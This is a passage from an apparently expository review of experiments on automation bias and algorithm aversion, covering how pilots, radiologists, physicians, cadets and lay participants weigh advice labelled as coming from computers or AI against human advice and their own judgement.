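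These results conflict less than the terms "aversion" and "appreciation" suggest. Önkal and colleagues compared the computer with an expert, while the human advice in the photograph experiment was the average guess of earlier participants. A person could sensibly trust a financial expert more than a statistical method, and a statistical method more than a crowd of amateurs, and would then show aversion in the first experiment and appreciation in the second. This also fits the early finding that people rated computers no more credible than human experts. But the tasks differed too, and people may think that predicting share prices requires more judgement than estimating body weight. To settle this, researchers would need to keep the task the same and change only who the human adviser was.

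People's general opinions about computers are a poor guide to how they treat a particular piece of advice. In *Vis Ex Machina*, Zehrung, Correll and colleagues (2021) asked 114 people with some experience of data analysis whether they preferred song recommendations from humans or from algorithms. They generally preferred humans. The participants then prepared a pitch for a new film using two panels of six charts about earlier films. One panel was labelled "human-curated" and the other "algorithmically generated", although people had made all the charts. When the panels were equally good, participants showed no clear preference for either label. They cared about whether the charts contained the data they wanted, such as budgets or ratings.

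The step from songs to charts is a weakness here, because someone may trust a friend's taste in music and still want software to choose a scatterplot. But the participants could also see for themselves whether the charts were useful, a check that the forecasters of share prices largely lacked.

### Right half the time

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) showed 295 people 40 photographs of real faces and 40 synthetic images, and asked them to judge which were real. Each face came with a prediction attributed to either an AI or humans. The researchers had made up the predictions so that exactly half were right, so the advice deserved no weight. They also varied which faces got correct predictions. They did not tell the participants any of this.

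The table shows how often people's answers agreed with the predictions. The last row gives the calculated rate at which they would have agreed by chance if they had seen no predictions and had judged 67% of the faces correctly, the unaided accuracy that Pearson and colleagues took from an earlier study.

| Supposed source | Agreed when it was right (of 40) | Agreed when it was wrong (of 40) | Total (of 80) |
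|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30.5 | 17.9 | 48.4 |
| Humans | 30.2 | 16.7 | 46.9 |
| No predictions | about 27 | about 13 | 40 |

People who thought the predictions came from an AI agreed with them on 1.5 more faces than the others did, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.37). The published standard errors imply a true difference of between about 0.4 fewer faces and 3.4 more. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of the label, but a small effect remains possible and could matter to an organisation that makes thousands of such judgements.

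The last row of the table suggests that people followed wrong predictions at least as readily as right ones. Pearson and colleagues found that people agreed with right predictions much more often than with wrong ones, and concluded that they used the guidance strategically. But anyone with some ability to recognise a synthetic face would show the same pattern even without reading the predictions. Compared with that baseline, people agreed with the right predictions on about three and a half more faces and with the wrong ones on about four more. Their overall accuracy was 66%, almost the same as without help, because the gains and losses cancelled out.

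That is mild over-reliance, and it had little to do with computers. Participants received no feedback after the practice rounds, so they could not find out that the predictions were worthless. They also lost no money by being wrong, because everyone got £5.

Pearson and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire with one set of hopeful statements about AI and one set of hostile ones, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". In the group with AI guidance, participants who rejected the hostile statements more strongly were worse at telling the faces apart. Each further point of disagreement on the five-point scale went with a score 0.19 lower, on a measure where 0 means no ability, 3 is close to perfect and the average was 0.90. Agreement with the hopeful statements made no difference. In the group with human guidance, neither attitudes to AI nor trust in other people had a significant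 effect. Pearson and colleagues conclude that AI guidance "may be uniquely placed to engender biases in humans".

This claim is stronger than the data support. An effect can be significant in one group but not in another and still be about the same size in both. Across all participants, the fall was 0.15 per point, so attitudes to AI probably had an effect in the same direction in the human-guidance group. A direct test of whether the two groups differed would have been more informative. The task also complicates the interpretation, because participants were looking for AI-made pictures. People who find AI sinister may have spent more time learning what AI-made faces look like, which would help them whoever gave the advice.

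### Cadets and civil servants

Most of these participants were volunteers with little at stake and no training for the task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who can expect to work with military AI. The cadets saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, right or wrong at random, and could keep their answer or switch. They also read on the label whether the adviser had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it.

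For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used 702 people from a survey that two of the team had run in nine countries in 2022. All 702 had done the same task, were 25 or younger, and had been to university.

| Share of answers switched | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

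Neither group responded significantly to whether the adviser was human. With this many answers, a true difference of two or three percentage points could have escaped notice, and in the full survey of about 9,000 adults the differences between labels were indeed significant. (The absolute levels are less certain than the comparisons, since the summary statistics in the same paper give switching rates about twice as high.)

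The cadets did respond to the adviser's testing, and switched almost twice as often when the adviser had completed it. This was sensible, because a tested system is more likely to be right than an untested one, while the label "AI" alone is very weak evidence of accuracy. Testing did not predict accuracy in this experiment because Kahn and colleagues set the advice at random, but the cadets did not know that.

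In the easier rounds, all three features of the aircraft were visible enough for a careful person to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues then looked only at wrong advice and, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes, estimated rates of 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

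Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education may explain the gap, though they say their experiment can't prove it. Skill is another possible explanation. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser. The statistical adjustment includes practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The gap may also have arisen because the two groups took the test in different circumstances and three years apart, one before ChatGPT's release and one after.

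Kahn and colleagues report that both groups showed algorithm aversion, defined as rejecting correct AI advice, in about 45% of the easier rounds, but this result may partly reflect how the rounds were counted. The public's percentage is based on 1,592 rounds. However, 702 people playing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in about four ninths of those rounds, would produce only about 1,560 easy rounds with advice in total. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the answer the person had already given. A cadet who recognised the aircraft, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then be counted as averse to algorithms.

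Civil servants, like the cadets, were indifferent to the label. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people received a prediction from an algorithm or an equivalent one from a human expert, along with warning signs from other sources. None of the experiments found the pattern expected from automation bias, in which people stick to the algorithm's prediction more than to the expert's. The first two had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

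In the second experiment, people followed advice more when it matched stereotypes about a social group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made them more cautious. If so, it may also have made them warier of algorithms, which weakens their result as evidence about civil servants in general, but it can't explain the results of the first two experiments.

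Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) report the clearest result on the other side in *Trust and reliance on AI*. Their participants made decisions that affected their own pay and other people. Merely knowing that an AI had generated the advice led participants to follow it even where it contradicted the information in front of them and their own assessment. This is the strong form of automation bias, and the label itself seems to have caused it. The result is hard to reconcile with the Dutch experiments, where people also had reasons to doubt the advice. One difference is that the Dutch participants compared an algorithm with an expert, the comparison in which computers tend to do worst. Another is that Klingbeil and colleagues used an abstract task from no particular field, so participants could not draw on knowledge of how such decisions usually go.

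### What turns appreciation into aversion

In most workplaces, people choose between the computer's output and their own judgement rather than another adviser's. A pharmacist, for example, weighs the stock table against their own recollection of the month. Logg and colleagues tested both kinds of choice and found that algorithm appreciation weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own instead of someone else's. People evidently think better of their own judgement than of other people's. A label experiment with a human adviser in the comparison group can therefore find appreciation among people who would still overrule the computer at work.

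Expertise strengthens this preference, which can make experts' forecasts less accurate. Logg and colleagues also tested professionals who regularly made forecasts at work. These professionals relied on the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. The Dutch journalists who trusted an article more under a journalist's byline may have shown a milder form of the same preference. The cadets, however, were better at the task than the public and took less advice from every source, but did not distrust the AI in particular. Confidence in one's own skill can make a person resist all advice, and only an experiment that also labels some advice as human can distinguish that from a dislike of computers.

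Nearly all the experiments above tell people little or nothing about how the adviser has performed, so they measure first impressions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people watch the adviser perform, and found that they lost confidence in a statistical model faster than in a human who made the same mistake. This bias is the opposite of the usual complaint that people believe computers too readily. It may also matter more for systems that people use daily, because every such system will eventually make a visible mistake. It is unclear how long the effect lasts, since a person who has seen one error in an afternoon's experiment is in a different position from one who has seen five errors in five years.

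The type of task does not consistently predict whether people prefer a computer or a human. The news experiments partly fit the idea that people trust computers with numbers and humans with taste, because the computer's byline lowered ratings of readability most and had little effect on credibility. Zehrung and colleagues also mention research in which people distrusted algorithms that made managers' decisions, partly because they found being managed by a machine dehumanising. But people preferred the expert for forecasts of share prices, a numerical task, and the algorithm for forecasts of romantic attraction.

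People may also respond more to a label when they see both kinds of source together. In Haim and Graefe's experiment, readers who saw one article rated automated and human-written news much alike, but readers who saw two at once preferred the automated article for credibility and the human one for readability. Zehrung and colleagues cite a similar result for Airbnb profiles, where people trusted supposedly AI-written profiles less, but only when they saw them next to human-written ones. A direct comparison may bring to mind assumptions that people would otherwise not think about, and it may also help participants guess what the experiment is about. With advice, however, Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to an algorithm than to a person whether they saw the two sources together or separately.

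Finally, some people believe almost any adviser. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, had 238 people play an investment game and answer questions about their personality and star sign. Each person then received predictions about their future as an investor, supposedly from an AI, astrology and personality psychology. The researchers had invented all of them. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the AI's predictions 0.66 points more valid than the astrological ones and no more valid than those from personality psychology. Whether the predictions were flattering mattered more than their source. People who received unflattering predictions rated them 1.19 points lower than people who received flattering ones.

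Those who believed the horoscope also tended to believe the AI, and believers in the paranormal gave the AI's predictions higher ratings. Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition". A more ordinary explanation is that some people rate anything a researcher shows them highly, which would produce the same correlations. Under either explanation, a high rating for an AI's prediction may depend more on the rater than on any special authority of computers. Lee and colleagues needed the other two sources to see this.

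## Experiments in which the computer is wrong

Label experiments show whether people prefer a computer's advice to a person's. To find out whether people repeat a computer's mistakes, researchers give participants a decision aid that is usually right, make it fail on trials chosen in advance, and count how many of its errors the participants adopt. In the pharmacist's case, the stock system might show the correct figure for 94 drugs and a wrong one for six, while the pharmacist could still check the ward records.

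That count means little on its own. A pharmacist who orders the wrong amount of four of the six drugs might have got two of those four wrong without any stock system. Researchers need a second group that does the same task unaided. They also need to score the other 94 drugs, because an aid that causes four errors and prevents ten is worth having. Several of the best-known experiments have no unaided group.

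### The wrong engine

In an often-quoted flight simulator experiment, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992, *Electronic Checklists*) had crews deal with an engine shutdown using a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. They report the same mistake among 25% of pilots with the traditional checklist.

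These percentages probably describe very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what seems to be the same simulation, with twelve crews from one airline and three checklists, two electronic and one paper. If each checklist went to four crews, 75% is three crews and 25% is one. Even if four of the eight crews in the two groups would have shut down the wrong engine with either checklist, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the automated group about 24% of the time, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

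The checklists also differed in more than whether they were on screen or paper. One electronic version required the crew to acknowledge each completed item, while the other detected completed items and marked them automatically. Crews with the automatic version could therefore read the state of the aircraft from the checklist, while crews with paper had to look at the instruments. A paper checklist also can't detect which engine is on fire. If only the automated checklist gave the wrong advice, as the account by Jovchevski and colleagues implies, the experiment compared crews who received wrong advice with crews who received none.

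Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who worked from the checklist with crews who worked from memory, and concluded that memory and automatic checklists both discourage crews from gathering information. Memory lacks the authority that computers supposedly have, so the danger may lie in any method that lets a crew finish a procedure without looking at the engines.

### A monitoring aid and its failures

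In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a larger experiment with an unaided group. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft in eight sessions of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile, they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

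Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced these events and gave instructions for handling them. Over 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others, so it was right on 88. Skitka told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, so the aid caused nearly all of these omission errors. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Of the 39 students counted, nine followed all six and only one followed none.

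Yet students with the aid did better overall. Skitka's averages show where they gained and lost:

| Events | Number | Correct with aid | Correct without aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The unaided figure for wrong instructions is the total minus the other rows. Students without the aid received no wrong instructions to follow, so they seem to have got full marks on those events by default. The comparison therefore slightly favors them, but students with the aid still did better.

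On average, students lost about half a correct response each time the aid failed and gained about an eighth each time it prompted them correctly. They did better with the aid overall because it was right seven times as often as it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the advantage would have disappeared once it failed on about one event in five.

The students followed two thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, but without the aid they would have made about five more errors per 100 events. The total score doesn't show that they had largely stopped catching what the aid missed. If they had stayed as alert as the unaided group and still benefited from the aid's correct prompts, they would have scored about 95. The total also counts every event equally, while in a real cockpit one missed alarm may matter more than ten routine radio calls.

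On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, when both figures were 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, so an exaggerated belief in its accuracy can't be the whole explanation. They may not have looked at the gauges while they were busy with the joystick, which would be weak automation bias. The experiment did not record whether they looked, and Skitka's later scenario studies examined that question.

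Skitka also found that students who felt the aid let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match). When she asked how often the aid had failed, students who gave higher estimates made fewer errors. She reports this as a puzzling sign that students who thought the aid more reliable made fewer errors. But higher estimates of failure suggest that they thought it less reliable, which would make the result unsurprising. They may have been more careful because they doubted the aid, or they may have known about its failures because they were already checking it.

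### Doctors with wrong suggestions

Radiologists also often gave wrong answers when a computer suggested them, even though they have years of training and, unlike students earning course credit, a professional interest in being right. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to the categories of BI-RADS, a standard system for reporting breast images. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

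The last column of the table combines the two published percentages in the proportions of those 40 images.

| Radiologists | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups scored lower than that, and the very experienced group scored barely higher. Experience helped radiologists when the suggestion was wrong but made almost no difference when it was right. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow the system when it wrongly suggested a higher category.

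The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. If inexperienced radiologists would have classified 60% of the images correctly on their own, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 points and right ones raised it by about 20. The experiment cannot show whether the supposed AI helped or hurt overall, because no group read the images without it. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, as Diagnostic Imaging reported.

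A smaller experiment published in July 2026 does have an unaided baseline. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine mammograms without help and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The final set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases in which it marked something. The readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers the AI missed when they worked unaided, but 39% when they used it.

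The AI's misses misled readers, but its false alarms had the opposite effect. Of the healthy cases that the AI marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without it. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked one normal mammogram when they worked alone, but only two did so after the AI had put three marks on it. Those marks had suspicion scores of 35% or less, which may have reassured readers.

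Because everyone read without the AI first, a general change between the rounds could also explain both results. Readers who had become more reluctant to call women back would catch fewer cancers and clear more healthy cases, with or without AI. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, notes that readers' eye movements changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong. This counts against a general change, though the differences were small. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers fixated 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

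Neither experiment resembles ordinary screening, in which few women have cancer and the AI errs less often. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Slightly fewer cancers surfaced between screenings with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76), though chance could explain that difference. The AI can therefore make readers worse on the cases it misses and still improve screening as a whole.

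An open-ended diagnosis is harder to check than a mark on an image. In 2025, the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using and questioning AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, while the rest got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

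The group given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, but the advice was flawed in only three. If the physicians lost nothing in the three cases with sound advice, they lost an average of about 28 points in the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice may have been larger. Physicians who spotted an error may also have stopped trusting the good advice, which would spread the loss across all six cases.

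The trial shows that physicians did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but it had no unaided group, so it can't show whether they would have done better alone. It also can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, does allow a comparison with unaided work. It reports that wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below baseline, while right ones raised the probability of a correct decision tenfold. The tenfold figure must refer to odds unless fewer than one decision in ten was correct without help.

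Doctors can also do worse by ignoring good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases, some with access to the older model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians would have scored higher if they had simply adopted GPT-4's answers, so under-reliance hurt their scores more than over-reliance did. Sánchez, who searched the literature up to August 2026, found no other randomised trial that compared physicians with and without a language model on open-ended diagnosis, and newer models may produce a different result.

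### Chatbots with deliberate errors

Researchers can run much larger experiments with puzzles than with patients. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which an obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

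In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven problems alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half the problems and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including problems on which they didn't consult it. Since it was right about half the time, they averaged roughly 51%, five points more than people working alone, even though they often deferred to it. Wharton Executive Education (2026) nonetheless blamed deference to the AI, rather than the AI itself, in its summary of the research.

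That result makes sense for people who would otherwise get more than half the answers wrong. Another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 450 people, included a group that did better alone. People without incentives solved 42.4% of problems unaided and 49.6% with the chatbot available. Those who were paid for correct answers and told after each answer whether it was right solved 64.2% unaided and 63.3% with the chatbot. Advice that is right half the time can help people who solve 42% of problems alone, but not people who solve 64%.

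The follow rate of 79.8% also overstates the harm. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach without help, so many who "followed" it would have been wrong anyway. Access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 points across all problems. If those who consulted it were otherwise like the rest, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the problems where they consulted it, which means that in about a quarter of the consultations where the chatbot gave a wrong answer, the person would otherwise have been right.

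Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Across their experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, they classified 73.2% of the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong as surrender. In 19.7% people rejected its answer and gave the right one, and in 7.1% they rejected it and were still wrong. But Shaw and Nave inferred scrutiny from the final answer alone. Someone who reaches the wrong answer of ten cents for the ball on their own, then asks the chatbot and gets the same answer, counts as having surrendered.

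The effect on confidence is harder to defend. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Their confidence was almost 12 points higher, but their accuracy was only about five points higher. Chatbot users who happened to get more wrong answers from it were no less confident.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions on which the AI would almost always be wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always answer "I don't know". In the third and fourth experiments (812 and 843 people), some participants gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one.

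| Experiment | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no money at stake | 28% | 10% | 17% | 1% |
| Third, money at stake | 33% | 17% | 21% | 2% |
| Fourth, no money at stake | 28% | 11% | 32% | 2% |
| Fourth, money at stake | 27% | 16% | 41% | 8% |

With no money at stake, people lost nothing by giving a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know", so they had little reason to admit ignorance. When a wrong answer lost as much money as a right one earned, people could expect to gain from answering only if they were more than 50% sure. In the third experiment, people with money at stake had an average confidence of 73.5 with AI and 37.7 without it. If those scores are read as percentages, the people with AI were usually right to answer given what they believed, but they were mistaken in believing that their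 answers were probably correct.

In the fifth experiment, with 853 people, everyone in the AI group saw the AI's answer whether or not they asked for it. With no money at stake, 35% of responses were "I don't know" without the AI and 1% with it. A tendency for people who already trust chatbots to consult them more can't explain this difference, because participants didn't choose whether to see the answer.

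Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was so bad, its effect cannot reflect sensible reliance on a reliable tool. The AI they used, Step 3.5 Flash, did give bad advice, but the participants did not know how bad it would be. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Someone used to such systems had good reason to expect a right answer. Most participants could also check the AI only against a faint memory of a film, so many of their errors were not automation bias in the strict sense. The fall in correct answers from 28% to 10% is more worrying because it suggests that some people had the right answer, by memory or by luck, and gave it up.

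### A human adviser who makes the same mistakes

The researchers in these experiments chose how often the aid failed, which determined much of its net effect. The monitoring aid failed on 12% of events, the mammography suggestions on 30% and the puzzle chatbot on about half of the problems, while the film AI was almost always wrong. Researchers need enough failures to analyze, but frequent failures make an aid look worse than a good system would in normal use. They also give people more chances to become suspicious. When failures are rare, people may be misled by a larger share of them, even though the aid does less harm in total.

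The experiments with an unaided group show that wrong advice from a computer can make people do worse than they would alone, but they don't show that it matters whether the advice comes from a computer. Skitka concluded that automation bias is "something unique to automated decision making contexts" because students without the aid missed almost nothing, but those students had no assistant of any kind. Her conclusion required a third group with a human assistant who called out the same events, stayed silent on the same six and gave the same six wrong instructions. Students busy with a joystick might have stopped watching the gauges with that assistant too. Skitka's study of two-person crews doesn't provide this comparison, because the colleague worked alongside the aid instead of replacing it.

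Sánchez describes an experiment that does make this comparison. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice but attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. In the experiment with real and synthetic faces, the label also made little difference to how often people agreed with wrong predictions. But an expert is a demanding comparison, and physicians might still follow a computer's wrong diagnosis more readily than the same diagnosis from a junior colleague. The experiment didn't test that possibility.

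## Theories of why people follow the computer, and tests between them

Since the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whichever label it carried, faith in computers can't be the only reason people repeat a computer's mistakes. Suppose the pharmacist orders 140 vials although the ward records on her desk add up to 104. She may have compared the two figures and believed the stock table. She may have been on the phone and never looked at the ward records, or decided that adding them up was not worth the time. Or she may have expected the hospital to blame the stock system if the order was wrong.

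Researchers have a theory for each of these possibilities, and the theories imply different remedies. A lecture on how often computers err might help a pharmacist who believes them too readily, but it would do little for one who is too busy to check their output.

### Belief, attention, effort and responsibility

The best-known theory of belief comes from the communications researcher S. Shyam Sundar (2008), who proposed in *The MAIN Model* that features of digital media trigger rules of thumb about credibility. One of these is the machine heuristic, which Waddell (2026) quotes in *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic* as "if a machine chose the story, then it must be objective". A stronger theory holds that people expect automation to be almost perfect. If so, they should overestimate how reliable a system is and lose faith abruptly when it fails, because an occasional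 error does not fit their idea of a machine. This theory would explain both algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey instead explain this mainly by attention. In their 2010 model, as described in Gadala's doctoral thesis *Automation Bias* (2017), a person with several tasks and a usually reliable aid moves attention to the tasks that seem to need it more. They may stop consulting other sources, or look at them without taking in what they see. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, add a feedback loop. People adjust their trust and checking to their experience with the aid, so while it works they have little reason to start checking again.

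According to theories of effort, people follow the aid because it saves them work, which is sometimes sensible. If six of the pharmacist's 100 figures are wrong and each figure takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes 300 minutes, or 50 minutes per error found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error could do. Gadala cites Wickens and colleagues, who argue that people often know an aid is imperfect but depend on it anyway to save mental effort for other work.

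The fourth theory comes from research on groups, where people tend to work less hard because they share responsibility. Someone may treat a decision aid as a teammate and make less effort, or treat it as something to blame if the decision is wrong. Some Canadian judges and lawyers, for example, used prediction software because it lowered their professional risk.

Two changes to an experiment would help to separate these theories:

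| Explanation | If the contrary information is in plain view | If the same advice comes from a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Errors continue | Errors fall |
| Attention | Errors mostly stop | Errors continue, if the colleague is usually right |
| Effort | Errors mostly stop | Errors continue, if the colleague is usually right |
| Responsibility | Errors continue | Errors continue, if the colleague can take the blame |

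### When the computer and the gauges disagree

Skitka made the first of these changes in three scenario studies. She showed students what a computer and a set of gauges reported, told them how reliable each was, and asked what they would do. If people discount other evidence once a computer has given its answer, the students should still have favoured the computer. If people normally err because they don't check the other evidence, the preference should have disappeared, since the students had already been shown the gauge readings.

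In the first scenario, 70 students imagined that they were flying an airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, one for each combination of computer reliability, gauge reliability and distance to an airport (near or far). The computer and the gauges could each be 50% reliable, 80% reliable, or at a top level that Skitka gives as 90% in some places and 99% in others. A choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

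The average was 0.01. With this many students, the margin of error is about 0.08, so people like them would choose the computer between about 46% and 55% of the time.

Individual students did differ, with averages clustering around −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka interprets these clusters as systematic preferences for one source or the other. Given the design, however, both groups may have gone by reliability and favoured one kind of source only to break ties. In 12 of the 18 choices one source was more reliable, the computer in six and the gauges in six, so a student who always followed the more reliable source would score zero across those 12. In the other six choices the two were equally reliable. A student who always broke these ties in the computer's favour would average 6 ÷ 18 = 0.33 across all 18 choices, and one who always favoured the gauges would average −0.33. Skitka's other results fit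 this explanation, because when the reliabilities differed, the great majority of choices followed the better source.

In the airliner scenario, both sources recommended turning off an engine. Skitka suspected that people might follow computers partly because computers usually tell them to do something. In the next two scenarios, therefore, one source raised an alarm and the other reported that all was well. The alarm came from the computer for some students and from the gauges for others. In one scenario, students imagined driving home in a new car with a possible oil failure and decided whether to pull over, in a safe or a dangerous part of town. In the other, they supervised a nuclear reactor that might be overheating and decided whether to shut it down, with or without a risk of releasing radioactivity.

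| Scenario | Students | Average choice (−1 gauges, +1 computer) | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 70 | 0.01 | ±0.08 |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | ±0.12 |
| Reactor | 61 | 0.04 | ±0.16 |

Again, students showed no overall preference for the computer, but they tended to follow whichever source raised the alarm. In the reactor scenario, they sided with the shutdown alarm in 68% of choices when it came from the computer and 69% when it came from the gauges. They sided with it more often when a missed fault could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, they favoured stopping only where it was safe to stop.

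This preference for action complicates the usual interpretation of commission errors. Decision aids often work as alarms, and the wrong instructions in Skitka's monitoring study told students to press a button. Some who obeyed may have thought pressing it was the safer choice, and might have done the same if a nervous colleague had told them to.

The scenarios also help explain the monitoring study. All 40 students who had the aid recalled that the gauges and map were accurate. Only three said the aid was completely reliable, and on average the students underestimated its reliability. If they had behaved like the students in the scenarios, they would have followed the gauges whenever the aid contradicted them, but they followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. The students in the scenarios read the gauges' report on the page and had to pass a comprehension check before choosing, while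 those in the monitoring study's simulator had to look away from a moving target to see a gauge. This difference is the best reason to think the simulator errors came mainly from a failure to check.

This is still an argument by elimination, and it draws on different students doing different tasks. Students who imagine they are pilots have no workload and nothing to lose. When they make 18 choices in which little changes except two percentages, they can easily guess that the percentages matter. The studies show that people can weigh a computer fairly against other evidence, but not that they do so in a real emergency such as an aircraft fire.

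The scenarios are also a weaker test of the machine heuristic than they appear. Gauges are machines too, so believing that machines are objective gave a student no reason to prefer the computer to the gauges. And Skitka told the students how reliable each source was, while the machine heuristic is about what people assume when they haven't been told.

### What people check before they err

Manzey and colleagues used a task that directly records how people check a computer's advice. Participants supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When something breaks, the computer offers a diagnosis, which participants can verify against tank levels, flow meters and graphs. Each reading stays hidden until they click on it and then appears for ten seconds, so the experimenters know which readings each person opened.

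In two earlier studies with this kind of task, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues report that these participants had generally not verified the aid's diagnoses properly, and that only a minority of participants who checked everything necessary made the mistake. Gadala cites another study in which the participants who made the mistake had checked an average of 61.5% of the necessary readings.

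Incomplete checking doesn't account for every error. In the study where 21% of participants went wrong, Gadala reports that 20% followed the wrong advice after checking enough. This presumably means 20% of those who erred, since otherwise almost nobody would have erred through incomplete checking. Manzey and colleagues conclude from their second experiment that commission errors can happen because people don't open the contrary information, open it but discount it, or open it but fail to take it in.

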